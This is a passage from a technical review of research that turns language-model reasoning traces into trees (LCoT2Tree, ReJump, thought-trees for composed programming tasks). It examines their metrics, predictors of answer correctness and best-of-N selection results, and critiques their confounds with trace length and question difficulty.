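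This is a known problem with GNN results. *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (Errica, Podda and colleagues, 2019) retested five GNN designs on nine collections of molecules and social networks, alongside simple models that received the same information about the nodes but ignored the links. The simple models did better on some datasets, so a good GNN score doesn't by itself show that the links were useful. The corresponding test for LCoT2Tree would give a flexible model the five numbers for each node without the links. The input would still contain some information about the tree, since depth and number of children are properties of the tree. Banfi and colleagues later ran LCoT2Tree in a more controlled comparison on GPQA, where it beat the length baseline by 1.6 to 5.3 points.

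Some of the predictors' accuracy may also come from detecting hard questions. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, point out that harder questions can lead to both longer traces and more wrong answers, so length can correlate with correctness even if it makes no difference on any given question. They therefore sampled 16 traces per question and compared each trace with the average for its own question. Jiang and colleagues pooled responses to different questions, so both of their predictors could benefit from estimating difficulty, and the GNN has more information for doing so. For example, part of its large gain on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, could come from telling easy subjects from hard ones.

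Repeated questions could make this worse. The LiveCodeBench data contained 16 responses to each of only 167 problems. Jiang and colleagues describe dividing the responses into training and test sets, but they don't mention keeping all the responses to one problem in the same set. If they didn't, the GNN could learn what responses to a particular hard problem look like and then be tested on other responses to that problem. This probably didn't matter much on LiveCodeBench, where the GNN gained almost nothing.

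The tree may also reflect some of DeepSeek-V3's own assessment of the answer. DeepSeek-V3 processes the full text, and the sketch prompt calls for steps without errors. If the model detects a mistake, it may write a different sketch, which would change the tree. The GNN doesn't process the words of the trace directly, but its input depends on how DeepSeek-V3 processed them.

Jaulmes and Alam (2026), in *LCoT-GV*, provide some indirect evidence on this. They built graphs of reasoning traces without a large language model, using a small classifier that judges whether one passage follows from another or contradicts it. When their GNN received only structural features, such as a node's numbers of parents and children, its accuracy was around chance on MATH, GPQA and MMLU-Pro (41 to 57 percent) and 66 to 70 percent on LiveCodeBench. So the structure extracted by the smaller model was much less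 informative. Perhaps the classifier's links were bad, especially for mathematics, or perhaps DeepSeek-V3's judgements account for much of what makes LCoT2Tree's trees informative. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Choosing among ten responses

Best-of-N selection is a better test in one respect, because all the candidates answer the same question and recognising a hard question doesn't help. Jiang and colleagues trained the GNN on one version of LiveCodeBench and used it to choose among ten responses to each of a set of difficult problems from a later version. They compared this with choosing the shortest response and with using reward models, which are language models trained to score answers. Outcome reward models score the whole response, and process reward models score each step.

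| Selection method | DeepSeek-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GNN on the tree | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Shortest response | 56.9% | 47.4% |
| Process reward model | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Outcome reward model | 50.8% | 42.1% |

The test sets seem to have been small. The percentages fit 65 problems for DeepSeek-32B and 57 for QwQ-32B, in which case the GNN's lead over the shortest response was three problems for each model. Its lead over the process reward model for QwQ-32B was a single problem. (An appendix gives the process reward model 62.9 percent for DeepSeek-32B, which would put it ahead of the GNN. That figure doesn't fit 65 problems and is identical to one in the neighbouring MATH column, so it is probably a copying error.)

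On difficult MATH problems, the GNN had a clearer lead over choosing the shortest response, scoring 66.0 percent against 56.7 for DeepSeek-32B and 67.8 against 55.9 for QwQ-32B. This is stronger evidence than the prediction experiment that the trees contain information beyond length, but it still doesn't separate the effect of the links from that of the GNN's other inputs.

However, the GNN's top choice was right less often than the most common answer among the ten, which scored 80.4 and 71.2 percent. When Jiang and colleagues weighted each vote by the GNN's score, the result for DeepSeek-32B rose to 82.5 percent, apparently a difference of two problems, and the result for QwQ-32B did not change. Counting votes takes almost no computation, while the GNN needs ten trees per question, each built with many calls to DeepSeek-V3. Selection by tree may be more useful for programming, where voting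 is harder to use because two correct programs rarely have the same text.

### Shapes that go with failure

To find out what the GNN had picked up on, Jiang and colleagues used GNNExplainer, a method that estimates how much each link in a graph contributes to a prediction. They looked at the most influential links in trees of incorrect responses and described four recurring patterns:

- **Over-branching:** many explorations or verifications start from a single node.
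- **Step redundancy:** the trace contains too many thoughts at one step of the sketch.
- **Direct reasoning:** the trace runs from one step to a much later one with hardly any branches.
- **Skipped thinking:** the trace jumps ahead several steps without the analysis in between.

Both too much branching and too little were associated with wrong answers, which may partly explain why a single cutoff on length does poorly. The evidence for the individual patterns is weaker. Jiang and colleagues counted them in 100 incorrect responses from three tasks, and without a matching count for correct responses, it's hard to know how distinctive they are. GNNExplainer also explains the GNN's prediction rather than the language model's mistake. Over-branching could cause errors, or a model could branch a lot because it is already failing to solve the problem.

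Some failures do not show in the tree's structure. Jiang and colleagues found traces with a good structure that reached a wrong answer because the model had misread the problem or made a calculation error. They also found traces that reached the right answer by guessing or by trying every possibility.

### Differences between tasks and models

The trees also differ by task. Given a tree from DeepSeek-32B, a GNN correctly identified whether the question came from MATH or GPQA 83.5 percent of the time, while predictions based on length were no better than guessing. In the examples Jiang and colleagues examined, MATH trees moved gradually to deeper steps through repeated backtracking. LiveCodeBench trees had wide parallel branches that the model rarely explored further. In GPQA trees, the model kept returning to the same nodes, and MMLU-Pro trees were shallow with few branches.

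Trees from different models were also often easy to tell apart. On MATH, the GNN distinguished DeepSeek-32B from Grok-3-mini-beta with 93.2 percent accuracy, but its accuracy was only 67.9 percent for DeepSeek-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Jiang and colleagues take the first result as a sign of fundamentally different reasoning styles. They attribute the second to DeepSeek-32B having learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, which is plausible.

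The way LCoT2Tree splits traces may explain at least some of this. It split the traces of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-32B and QwQ-32B at seven cue phrases. For Seed and Grok it used those seven and eight more, including "Now" and "Let's check". Most of the high accuracies come from comparing trees made with different lists. On MATH, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, accuracy was between 62 and 75 percent for pairs of models that shared a list, and between 72 and 99 percent for pairs that didn't. On LiveCodeBench, however, the GNN separated DeepSeek-32B and DeepSeek-R1 with 86.3 percent accuracy even though they shared a list. (The published figures for that pair are identical to those for DeepSeek-32B and Grok, so one set may be a copying error.) The models that needed a longer list presumably do write differently, but the GNN might be detecting differences in how they phrase a change of direction, or in how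 the program cut up the text, as much as differences in how they reason.

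## ReJump: a tree with a record of the order of visits

A tree shows which step builds on which, but not when the model worked on a step or whether it returned to that step later. LCoT2Tree handles this by adding a new node for every thought, so a check or a repeated attempt becomes an extra branch. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead draws each step once and separately records the order in which the trace visits the steps.

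### The two layers

Each node in the tree layer is a partial solution, as in Tree of Thoughts, and a link means that the child builds directly on the parent. The nodes are therefore more like the states of knowledge in a problem behavior graph than segments of text.

The jump layer is a list of moves i₀ → i₁ → … → i_K from the root to the final solution. Each move has one of three labels. A "calculate" move derives a partial solution, a "backtrack" move returns to an earlier node so the model can try something else from there, and a "verify" move returns to a node to check it. Zeng and colleagues call the moves jumps because they can connect nodes that aren't linked in the tree.

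The rectangle trace would look like this (the real extractor would probably merge some of these small steps):

```
0  Problem: perimeter 20, area 24; find the longer side
└─ 1  x+y=10
   └─ 2  xy=24
      ├─ 3  5 and 5: 25
      ├─ 4  7 and 3: 21
      └─ 5  6 and 4: 24
         └─ 7  The longer side is 6

calculate  0 → 1 → 2 → 3
backtrack  3 → 2
calculate  2 → 4
backtrack  4 → 2
calculate  2 → 5
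verify     5 → 0 → 5
calculate  5 → 7
```

Segment 6 has no node of its own. It checks 6 and 4 against the perimeter given in the problem, so it becomes one verify move to the root and another back.

Zeng and colleagues argue that a single-layer graph mixes up different behaviours. A link from step 9 back to step 4 could mean that the model checked step 4, resumed from it or derived it again. Labels on the links would solve part of this problem, but a graph with at most one link between each pair of nodes still couldn't show that the model went back to step 4 three times, or the order of its visits.

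### Six measures and three traces

Most of the measures depend on calculate moves that arrive at a leaf (a node without children). These moves can be called attempts. A verify move to a leaf doesn't count as one.

- Solution count: the number of leaves, including dead ends.
- Jump distance: the average number of tree links between one attempt and the next.
- Success rate: the share of attempts that reach a correct answer.
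- Verification rate: the share of moves with the label "verify".
- Overthinking rate: the share of attempts that come after the first correct one.
- Forgetting rate: the share of traces in which a calculate move arrives at a leaf that the trace has already reached.

If the attempts in a trace reach the leaves a₁, …, a_M, and d(u, v) is the number of links on the path between two nodes, the jump distance is

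d_jump = [d(a₁, a₂) + … + d(a_M₋₁, a_M)] / (M − 1).

In the original rectangle trace, the attempts are at nodes 3, 4 and 7. The distance from node 3 to node 4 is two links and from node 4 to node 7 is three, so the jump distance is their average, 2.5.

Two other traces have the same tree. In the first, the model tries 5 and 5 again after 7 and 3 fails, then finds 6 and 4 and doesn't check it. In the second, it finds 6 and 4 immediately and states the answer, then tries 5 and 5, then 7 and 3, in case another pair works, before returning to its answer.

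| | Original | Repeats a guess | Continues after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in order of visits | 0 1 2 3 2 4 2 5 0 5 7 | 0 1 2 3 2 4 2 3 2 5 7 | 0 1 2 5 7 2 3 2 4 7 |
| Solution count | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Jump distance | 2.5 | 2.33 | 2.5 |
| Success rate | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Verification rate | 2/10 | 0/10 | 1/9 |
| Overthinking rate | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Forgetting | no | yes | no |

Only the solution count can be read off the tree. The other measures need the jump layer.

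The metrics also depend on the extractor's labels. For the last trace, the table lists the final return to node 7 as a verify move. If the extractor labelled it "calculate", the trace would count as forgetting, its success rate would rise to 2/4 and its overthinking rate to 3/4. The definitions don't settle such cases. Zeng and colleagues write at one point that calculate moves create new nodes while the other two kinds revisit old ones. Taken literally, this would make forgetting impossible.

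"Forgetting" is also a strong word for repeating an attempt, because the earlier attempt is still in the model's input and the model may have had a reason to redo the calculation. A trace with many attempts also has more chances to repeat one. DeepSeek-R1's traces on the Game of 24 had 17.4 leaves on average, and 78 percent of them contained a repeat. Its traces on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, averaged 1.5 leaves, and 3 percent contained a repeat.

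*ARBOR* (2026) describes a finer way to detect repetition. A program builds the tree one step at a time and compares each new step with the results already in it. It can flag steps where the model derives any earlier result again, not just a leaf, or builds on a hypothesis it has already rejected. It also flags repeated checks of a result when nothing the result depends on has changed, whereas ReJump's verification rate counts both useful and redundant checks.

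Other papers keep the order in different ways. *STOP* (2026), a paper on shortening reasoning traces, groups several segments into one node of the tree and keeps a separate list of all segments in written order. *TsuGO* (2026), a study of language models on Go problems, gives every node a timestamp. A switch from one candidate move to another is a jump, and a switch to a candidate the model has already considered is backtracking.

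### Comparing two traces

To compare the trees T and T′ of two traces, Zeng and colleagues use an edit distance, TED, which is the smallest number of nodes one must insert or delete to turn one tree into the other. If |V| and |V′| are the numbers of nodes, the similarity is

Sim_T(T, T′) = 1 − TED(T, T′) / max(|V|, |V′|).

Suppose another model solves the rectangle problem without a wrong guess, so its tree is the chain 0 → 1 → 2 → 5 → 7. Deleting nodes 3 and 4 from the original tree produces this chain, so the distance is 2 and the similarity is 1 − 2/7, or about 0.71. The score can be negative, so it isn't a percentage of matching nodes. For example, a chain of ten nodes compared with a root that has nine children scores −0.6.

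Jump similarity compares how the labels follow one another. For each trace, a 3 × 3 table gives the probability that a move with one label comes directly after a move with another. In the original rectangle trace, a calculate move is followed by another calculate move two times in five, by backtracking two times in five and by verification one time in five. The similarity is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two traces' tables. This divergence is a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical.

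Zeng and colleagues warn that both scores can hide important differences. Two trees with the same shape may contain different mathematics, since the edit distance ignores what is in the nodes. Two traces with a jump similarity of 1 may also differ in timing. For example, with c, b and v for the three labels, the sequences c c b c v v c and c v v c c b c contain the same adjacent pairs, so their similarity is 1, although one model backtracks early and checks late while the other does the reverse. Zeng and colleagues instead compare a model that does all its checking at the end with one that alternates between calculating and checking, which doesn't quite work because those two models would have different tables.

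### The extractor and its checks

The extractor calls the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro twice. In the first call, the model generates the tree, with a problem, a parent and a result for each node. In the second, it receives the tree and the original trace and generates the list of moves.

The first prompt for MATH-500 allows a new branch only where the trace abandons one approach for another. Steps within an uninterrupted attempt must form a single chain, even if they are mathematically independent. This contradicts the definition of a link as a direct prerequisite. For example, the rule would put xy = 24 below x + y = 10, as in the drawing above. The trees therefore show abandoned approaches more than logical dependence.

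Zeng and colleagues tested the extractor on 82 Game of 24 traces with known structures. They designed structures of 4 to 20 nodes and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a trace for each, which people then reviewed and corrected. The extracted structures had an average tree similarity of 0.943 and an average jump similarity of 0.940 to the originals. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the extractor, the scores were 0.867 and 0.672. All six measures correlated at 0.91 or higher with the values from the original structures.

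This test was probably easy because the same model wrote the traces and extracted their structures, and because the traces were small. Zeng and colleagues show a real DeepSeek-R1 trace with nearly 40 nodes and 56 moves.

For MATH-500, people judged 81 percent of the structures extracted from real DeepSeek-R1 traces to be correct, and 80 percent of those from real QwQ-32B traces. When the extractor ran three times on each trace, at least one result was correct for 90 percent of DeepSeek-R1 traces and 94 percent of QwQ-32B traces, but a user would need some way to tell which result was correct.

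A second experiment deliberately introduced errors. Merging 10 percent of the nodes changed jump distance by 10.8 percent on average. Flipping 10 percent of the labels changed the verification rate by 14.7 percent but left the other measures unchanged. The lack of change in the other measures is odd, because turning a calculate move to a leaf into a verify move removes an attempt and should affect several of them. Perhaps the flips didn't include such moves.

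Extracting the tree seems to work better than asking for the numbers directly. When Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the solution count directly from the text, it was off by 2.12 on average, compared with 0.62 when the count came from the extracted tree. For forgetting, the difference was negligible (87 versus 89 percent correct).

### Differences between models and tasks

Zeng and colleagues compared five reasoning models on the two tasks. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini Beta had similar accuracy on MATH-500 (86 and 83 percent) and the Game of 24 (94 and 97 percent). But DeepSeek-R1 tried more solutions and made longer jumps between them, while a larger share of Grok's attempts succeeded.

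Claude 3.7 Sonnet explored and verified the least, and solved only 58 percent of the Game of 24 puzzles. These results are weak evidence about the model because Zeng and colleagues had limited it to 1,048 tokens. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, it solved all the puzzles.

The average distance between attempts varied more by task than by model. A complete attempt at the Game of 24 takes three steps, so two attempts can be at most six links apart. DeepSeek-R1's average of 5.17 means that it usually went back to the original four numbers, or close to them, before trying again. On MATH-500 its average was 1.79.

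A classifier trained on the six measures predicted whether answers were correct with 92.0 percent accuracy on MATH-500 and 79.8 percent on the Game of 24. Always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 69.3 and 67.7 percent. The MATH-500 result is close to circular because success rate accounted for 85 percent of the classifier's feature importance, and the extractor finds the success rate by comparing each leaf with the correct answer. For a trace with one or two leaves, that is almost the same as grading the final answer. On the Game of 24, jump distance was the most important measure, at 27 percent.

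Reasoning models did better on the Game of 24 mainly because they made more attempts. QwQ-32B solved 89 percent of the puzzles, while Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary language model of the same size, solved 42 percent. QwQ-32B's traces had an average of 17.8 leaves, each representing an attempt, compared with 4.8 for Qwen2.5-32B. Its success rate per attempt was slightly lower, at 21 percent compared with 24 percent.

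The table shows the most informative comparison, between a 14-billion-parameter model before and after distillation from DeepSeek-R1. Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's output.

| | Before | After | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 70% | 50% | 85% |
| Verification rate, MATH-500 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy, Game of 24 | 42% | 64% | 98% |
| Solution count, Game of 24 | 6.7 | 17.7 | 17.4 |
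| Success rate, Game of 24 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

After distillation, the smaller model made as many attempts as DeepSeek-R1 and checked almost as often, but its attempts were no more likely to succeed than before. This helped in a game that rewards persistence and apparently hurt on MATH-500. Accuracy alone would not have explained why the two results differed.

The similarity scores also support this, though less clearly. On MATH-500, the model's jump similarity to DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0.771 to 0.878, while its tree similarity barely changed, from 0.715 to 0.728. Adding more worked examples from DeepSeek-R1 to the prompts of ordinary models also raised jump similarity, while tree similarity and accuracy showed no consistent trend.

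To see how the measures change during reinforcement learning, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on the Game of 24, and examined four checkpoints of each. Success rates rose on both tasks. Jump distance rose on the Game of 24 and fell on MATH-500, which they interpret as each model adapting to the behaviour rewarded on its task. That is plausible, but the two runs used different models. Responses were also limited to 2,048 tokens, which may have discouraged exploration on the longer MATH-500 problems regardless of whether exploration helped.

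### Selecting answers and prompts

Because long jumps were associated with success on the Game of 24, Zeng and colleagues tried best-of-N selection with jump distance as the score and three answers per puzzle.

| Method | QwQ-32B | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 76% | 77% |
| Longest trace | 76% | 77% |
| Most solutions | 74% | 77% |
| Vote weighted by jump distance | 80% | 81% |
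| Largest jump distance | 82% | 84% |

They also wrote four prompts that encourage exploration and picked the one that produced the largest jump distance. Compared with the default prompt, accuracy rose from 73 to 78 percent for QwQ-32B and from 76 to 82 percent for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Zeng and colleagues report relative gains of 6.8 to 9.1 percent from selecting answers and prompts, equivalent to 5 to 7 percentage points.

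The comparison with the longest trace shows that jump distance wasn't just a proxy for length. The number of solutions didn't help either, so the useful information seems to be how far apart the attempts were, which requires both layers to measure. However, simply asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify how exploratory each trace was, without extracting anything, also gave 82 percent for QwQ-32B, but only 77 percent for Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

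The prompt experiment is weaker evidence. It compares the chosen prompt only with the default, not with the other three, so any prompt that encouraged exploration might have done as well. Answers in the Game of 24 are also easy to check, so selecting them doesn't require a tree.

For other tasks, the user has to know whether to prefer long or short jumps. On Sudoku and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, Zeng and colleagues chose the trace with the smallest jump distance. Compared with a majority vote, this raised Grok 3 Mini Beta's accuracy from 91 to 96 percent on Sudoku and from 31 to 38 percent on ZebraLogic. They did not compare the method with choosing by length on these puzzles. The selected Sudoku traces had an average jump distance of only 0.71, so many probably contained a single attempt, and picking the shortest trace might have worked just as well.

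## Thought-trees for programming tasks

Researchers can check many programming answers by running code, and they can make harder tasks by combining easier programs. Fang and colleagues used both methods to study reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They object to treating a trace as a flat sequence, so they turned each finished trace into a "thought-tree", citing Tree of Thoughts as a precedent. They then tested whether measurements of the tree and the text could predict whether the answer was correct.

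### Harder tasks from joined programs

The tasks come from three benchmarks. In CRUXEval, the model predicts what a short Python function returns for a given input. In SAFIM, it fills in a missing block of code, and in CodeLingua, it translates a program into another language. Level 1 is a single task. For level 2, software finds two programs where one outputs the type of data the other accepts, and chains them. Level 3 chains three programs. Running the original programs gives the correct result, so nobody has to write new answers. The model is also unlikely to have seen the combination in training.

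In one of their examples, f₁ takes a string and returns 'space' if it contains nothing but whitespace, and 'no' otherwise. The function f₂ replaces a with b, b with c, c with d and d with e, then counts how often each resulting letter occurs. The level 2 task is to work out f₂(f₁(x)). If x is a single space, f₁ returns 'space', f₂ changes its letters to s, p, b, d and e, and the answer is [1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. (The heading of their figure has the functions in the opposite order, which can't work because f₂ returns a list and f₁ needs a string.)

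Joining programs doesn't always add much difficulty. Since f₁ has only two possible outputs, the composed task has only two possible answers, and the other is [1, 1]. In another published example, f₁ trims the string "Makers of a Statement" and f₂ only checks whether the result is all whitespace, so almost any mistake in trimming would leave the final answer unchanged.

The table shows how often the models were right, in percent.

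| | R1, level 1 | R1, level 2 | R1, level 3 | QwQ, level 1 | QwQ, level 2 | QwQ, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval | 94.1 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 82.6 | 74.5 | 72.4 |
| SAFIM | 69.5 | 17.4 | 16.2 | 48.9 | 12.9 | 9.4 |
| CodeLingua, Java to C | 94.0 | 91.6 | 90.0 | 84.4 | 72.0 | 55.0 |
| CodeLingua, Python to C | 82.4 | 86.0 | 85.2 | 65.6 | 60.2 | 46.0 |
| CodeLingua, Java to Fortran | 58.4 | 52.8 | 48.0 | 42.4 | 27.6 | 11.3 |

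Having two chances to make a mistake doesn't fully explain the drop on SAFIM. If DeepSeek-R1 had an independent 69.5 percent chance of filling each gap correctly, it would fill both correctly about 48 percent of the time, but it did so only 17 percent of the time. Fang and colleagues inspected failures and found that the models lost track of values passed between programs or repeated the same sentences until they ran out of tokens.

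Some independent evidence suggests that combining tasks is hard in itself. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), with a limit of 2,000 reasoning tokens, DeepSeek-R1 failed 31 percent of composed tasks even though it could solve every part. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a milder decline than SAFIM's. The average score of 15 models that solved graph problems by writing code fell from 58.2 to 38.2 percent as the number of combined tasks rose from one to four.

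But the SAFIM levels differ in other ways too. Level 1 includes Java, C and C# as well as Python, while the prompts for the higher levels describe a chain of Python programs and require the answer in a particular format. Each program in the chain has its own problem description but takes its input from an unrelated program. A model could fill the gap correctly for the described problem and still fail because the program received input that the description ruled out. It's hard to know how much of the collapse comes from this.

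CRUXEval is a poor fit for the term "real-world", which Fang and colleagues use for their benchmarks. The language model Code Llama wrote its 800 functions, which are 3 to 13 lines long, and a filter removed anything that a good programmer couldn't work through in about a minute (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, *CRUXEval*, 2024). According to *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025), CRUXEval problems also make models look better at code reasoning than real projects do. CodeLingua does include code from two real projects.

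### Building the tree

A rule-based program merges neighbouring sentences into segments. It uses cue words such as "wait" and "alternatively", the length of the sentences, and the places where code begins or ends. (In their account of the experiments, Fang and colleagues list segmentation among the jobs of two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-235B, so the rules may not have done all of it.)

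A language model then labels each segment's function as code analysis, mental execution (simulating the code on an input), test generation, bug fixing, language mapping, high-level plan or empty (no meaningful reasoning). The prompt includes the segment but not the text around it. In one published trace, the segment that states the final answer is labeled "empty".

The tree itself comes from a separate series of requests. Each time, the language model receives the tree so far and one new segment, and it chooses a parent for the segment and one of three relations:

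- Continuation: the segment adds detail, evidence or clarification to its parent.
- Contrast: it proposes a different or opposing idea.
- Rephrase: it expresses the same idea in other words.

Here is how this might work for f₂(f₁(" ")). Segments 0 to 3 are shortened from the published example, but the rest of the trace and all the links are made up. Unlabeled links are continuations.

```
0  We are given two functions: f1 and f2
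├─ 1  First, let's analyze f1: f1(text)
│  └─ 2  does: skip whitespace, return 'space' or 'no'
└─ 3  Now compute f2(f1(" ")). Step 1: evaluate f1(" ")
   └─ 4  Nothing but whitespace, so 'space'
      └─ 5  f2 gives s, p, b, d, e: [1, 1, 1, 1, 1]
         ├─ 6  Or do a and c both end up as e? Then [1, 1, 3]   [Contrast]
         └─ 7  No, letters change once: [1, 1, 1, 1, 1]         [Rephrase]
```

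The mid-sentence cut between segments 1 and 2, just after a piece of code, is in the published example. Segment 7 directly follows segment 6 and rejects it, but also repeats the result in segment 5. The language model has to assign each segment a single parent, and here it assigns segment 5, so the tree doesn't record the rejection.

Unlike LCoT2Tree, this method needs no sketch of the solution, because the language model can attach a segment to any earlier node. But the prompt grows with the tree. One of the published CodeLingua traces has 213 segments. If every prompt repeats all the earlier segments, the model processes about 22,600 segments to place those 213. The published level 2 trace from CRUXEval has only six segments.

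### Predicting correctness

Fang and colleagues represent each trace as 54 numerical features. Ten describe the shape of the tree, including its depth, number of nodes and average branching factor. Others describe the text, such as its length, its share of code and its proportion of distinct words. A third group records how often each functional label occurs.

The language model chose a relation for every segment, but the relations don't appear in any of the three groups as the paper describes them. The text features represent backtracking as a count of explicit signs that the model is revising an earlier step. The predictor therefore has no direct information about which branch contradicted which.

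The predictor is a random forest, a collection of simple decision rules (here 50) that vote on the outcome. Each pairing of benchmark and model has its own forest, trained on 80 percent of the level 1 traces and tested on the remaining level 1 traces and those from levels 2 and 3. This is a harder test than predicting on more tasks of the same kind, because the forest's training data includes no traces about composed tasks.

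The classifier correctly judged at most 89 percent of traces, a figure it reached for QwQ-32B on level 1 of CRUXEval. The model's answers there were right 83 percent of the time, so a predictor that ignored the trace and always guessed "correct" would score about 83 percent.

Fang and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it can be calculated from the model accuracies they report. In the table below, "guess" means always predicting the more common outcome at that level. They don't state the balance of right and wrong traces in the level 1 test sets, so the guess column assumes that it matches the whole benchmark. For CodeLingua, the column also assumes that the three language pairs have equal weight.

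| | R1, guess | R1, classifier | QwQ, guess | QwQ, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, level 1 | 94% | 88% | 83% | 89% |
| CRUXEval, level 2 | 79% | 75% | 75% | 77% |
| CRUXEval, level 3 | 79% | 73% | 72% | 74% |
| SAFIM, level 1 | 69% | 79% | 51% | 79% |
| SAFIM, level 2 | 83% | 83% | 87% | 74% |
| SAFIM, level 3 | 84% | 81% | 91% | 71% |
| CodeLingua, level 1 | 78% | 73% | 64% | 68% |
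| CodeLingua, level 2 | 77% | 75% | 53% | 68% |
| CodeLingua, level 3 | 74% | 76% | 63% | 65% |

The classifier is ahead in nine of the 18 comparisons, behind in eight and tied in one. Its best result is on level 1 of SAFIM with QwQ-32B, where right and wrong answers are about equally common and it beats guessing by 28 points. The features clearly carry information there, but as with LCoT2Tree, some of it may be about the difficulty of the question.

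For DeepSeek-R1 on level 1 of CRUXEval, the classifier scored 88 percent, while always guessing "correct" would have scored 94. DeepSeek-R1 got only about 47 of the 800 tasks wrong, so the classifier had few failures to learn from. In an appendix, Fang and colleagues test a version trained on all three levels together. It scores 94 percent on level 1, the same as always guessing "correct", and its F1 score for wrong traces is 0.00, which means it didn't catch any. F1 combines the share of wrong traces that a classifier catches with the share of the traces it flags that are actually wrong.

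The comparison is a little unfair to the classifier at levels 2 and 3, because the guess is based on the balance of outcomes at those levels, while the classifier learned only from level 1. On SAFIM with DeepSeek-R1, "correct" is the better guess at level 1 but would be right only 17 percent of the time at level 2. The classifier scored 83 percent at level 2, so it must have switched to predicting failure for most traces, possibly just because composed tasks produce longer traces.

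The target language alone may explain the CodeLingua results. One of the classifier's features records whether that language is Fortran, and both models are much worse at Fortran than at C. For QwQ-32B, a rule that predicts success for every translation into C and failure for every translation into Fortran would score about 69, 68 and 63 percent at the three levels, if the three language pairs are weighted equally. The classifier scored 68, 68 and 65 percent. The trace features therefore seem to have added almost nothing to what can be predicted from the target language.

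In the version trained on all levels, accuracy rose from 65 to 88 percent for QwQ-32B on level 3 of CodeLingua, and from 73 to 87 percent for DeepSeek-R1 on level 3 of CRUXEval. These gains don't really support Fang and colleagues' further conclusion that training on composed tasks makes little difference. The scores are well above guessing, which is better evidence that the features are useful than the headline result is, but the gains mean that what a classifier learns from single programs transfers only partly to composed ones.

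### Tree shape and length

A random forest estimates how much each feature contributes to its predictions. On SAFIM, trace length was the most important feature for both models, accounting for 10 percent of the total importance for DeepSeek-R1 and 13 percent for QwQ-32B. On CRUXEval, the top feature was the number of segments for DeepSeek-R1 and the variety of words for QwQ-32B. A measure of tree shape ranked first in only one of the six cases. This was depth relative to the number of nodes, for QwQ-32B on CodeLingua.

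Several of the other features also partly measure length. The number of nodes in the tree gives largely the same information as the number of segments. The proportion of different words tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words recur. A random forest divides importance among overlapping features, so we can't tell from the rankings how much the tree contributes on its own.

Failed traces tended to have more nodes, segments and words, and a less varied vocabulary. On CRUXEval, they also tended to contain more mental execution and less code analysis. On CodeLingua, failed traces tended to contain more code analysis, and Fang and colleagues suggest this is because the models kept describing the original program instead of translating it. Traces with deep trees also did better there than those with broad ones.

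To test whether the tree was needed, they trained classifiers on parts of the feature set, including one on only the nine features related to length. This version is close to the flexible length baseline that was missing for LCoT2Tree. For QwQ-32B, it was much less accurate than the full version at levels 2 and 3 of SAFIM and at the higher levels of CRUXEval. So the full feature set contains information beyond length, though even the full version did worse than guessing at those SAFIM levels.

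Another version dropped the ten features that describe the tree's shape and kept the other 44. Fang and colleagues report a loss from this in one case, SAFIM with DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that classifiers need all 54 features to avoid such drops, which fairly describes the risk but is weak evidence that the tree features help in general. They also found that 10 to 20 features chosen at random usually did about as well as all 54, so most of the information is repeated across features. They didn't test the ten tree features alone.

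### Retrying suspicious traces

If an unusual tree suggests a wrong answer, a user could discard the trace and run the model again. Fang and colleagues tried this on CRUXEval and SAFIM. They selected traces that were more than 1.96 standard deviations from the average correct trace on at least one of the main features, then added guidance before the problem and reran the model. For CRUXEval, they instructed the model to keep its reasoning concise and avoid redundant backtracking.

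The introduction describes the result as an accuracy improvement of up to 80 percent, which refers to 16 of 20 traces by DeepSeek-R1 at level 1 of CRUXEval. With so few traces, the true recovery rate could plausibly be between about 58 and 92 percent. Correcting 16 answers out of 800 would raise the model's overall accuracy by two percentage points, from 94 to 96.

The table shows how many of the selected traces led to a correct answer on the new attempt.

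| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 11 of 51 (22%) | 10 of 66 (15%) |
| CRUXEval, QwQ-32B | 42 of 65 (65%) | 4 of 30 (13%) | 28 of 104 (27%) |
| SAFIM, DeepSeek-R1 | 47 of 119 (39%) | 22 of 106 (21%) | 13 of 78 (17%) |
| SAFIM, QwQ-32B | 39 of 241 (16%) | 25 of 397 (6%) | 13 of 332 (4%) |

Recovery was much lower on composed tasks, which Fang and colleagues take as a sign of deeper failures that another attempt can't fix. That seems reasonable, especially for SAFIM, where the models rarely succeed at those levels.

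A bigger problem is that the experiment tested retries only on traces already known to be wrong. A user who has the correct answer doesn't need a tree to find those traces. Without the correct answer, the user would also retry some correct traces, and some of those would turn into wrong answers. The experiment doesn't measure how many. In some programming work, a user can run tests to find out that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one, but then the tests could trigger the retry and the tree would again be unnecessary.

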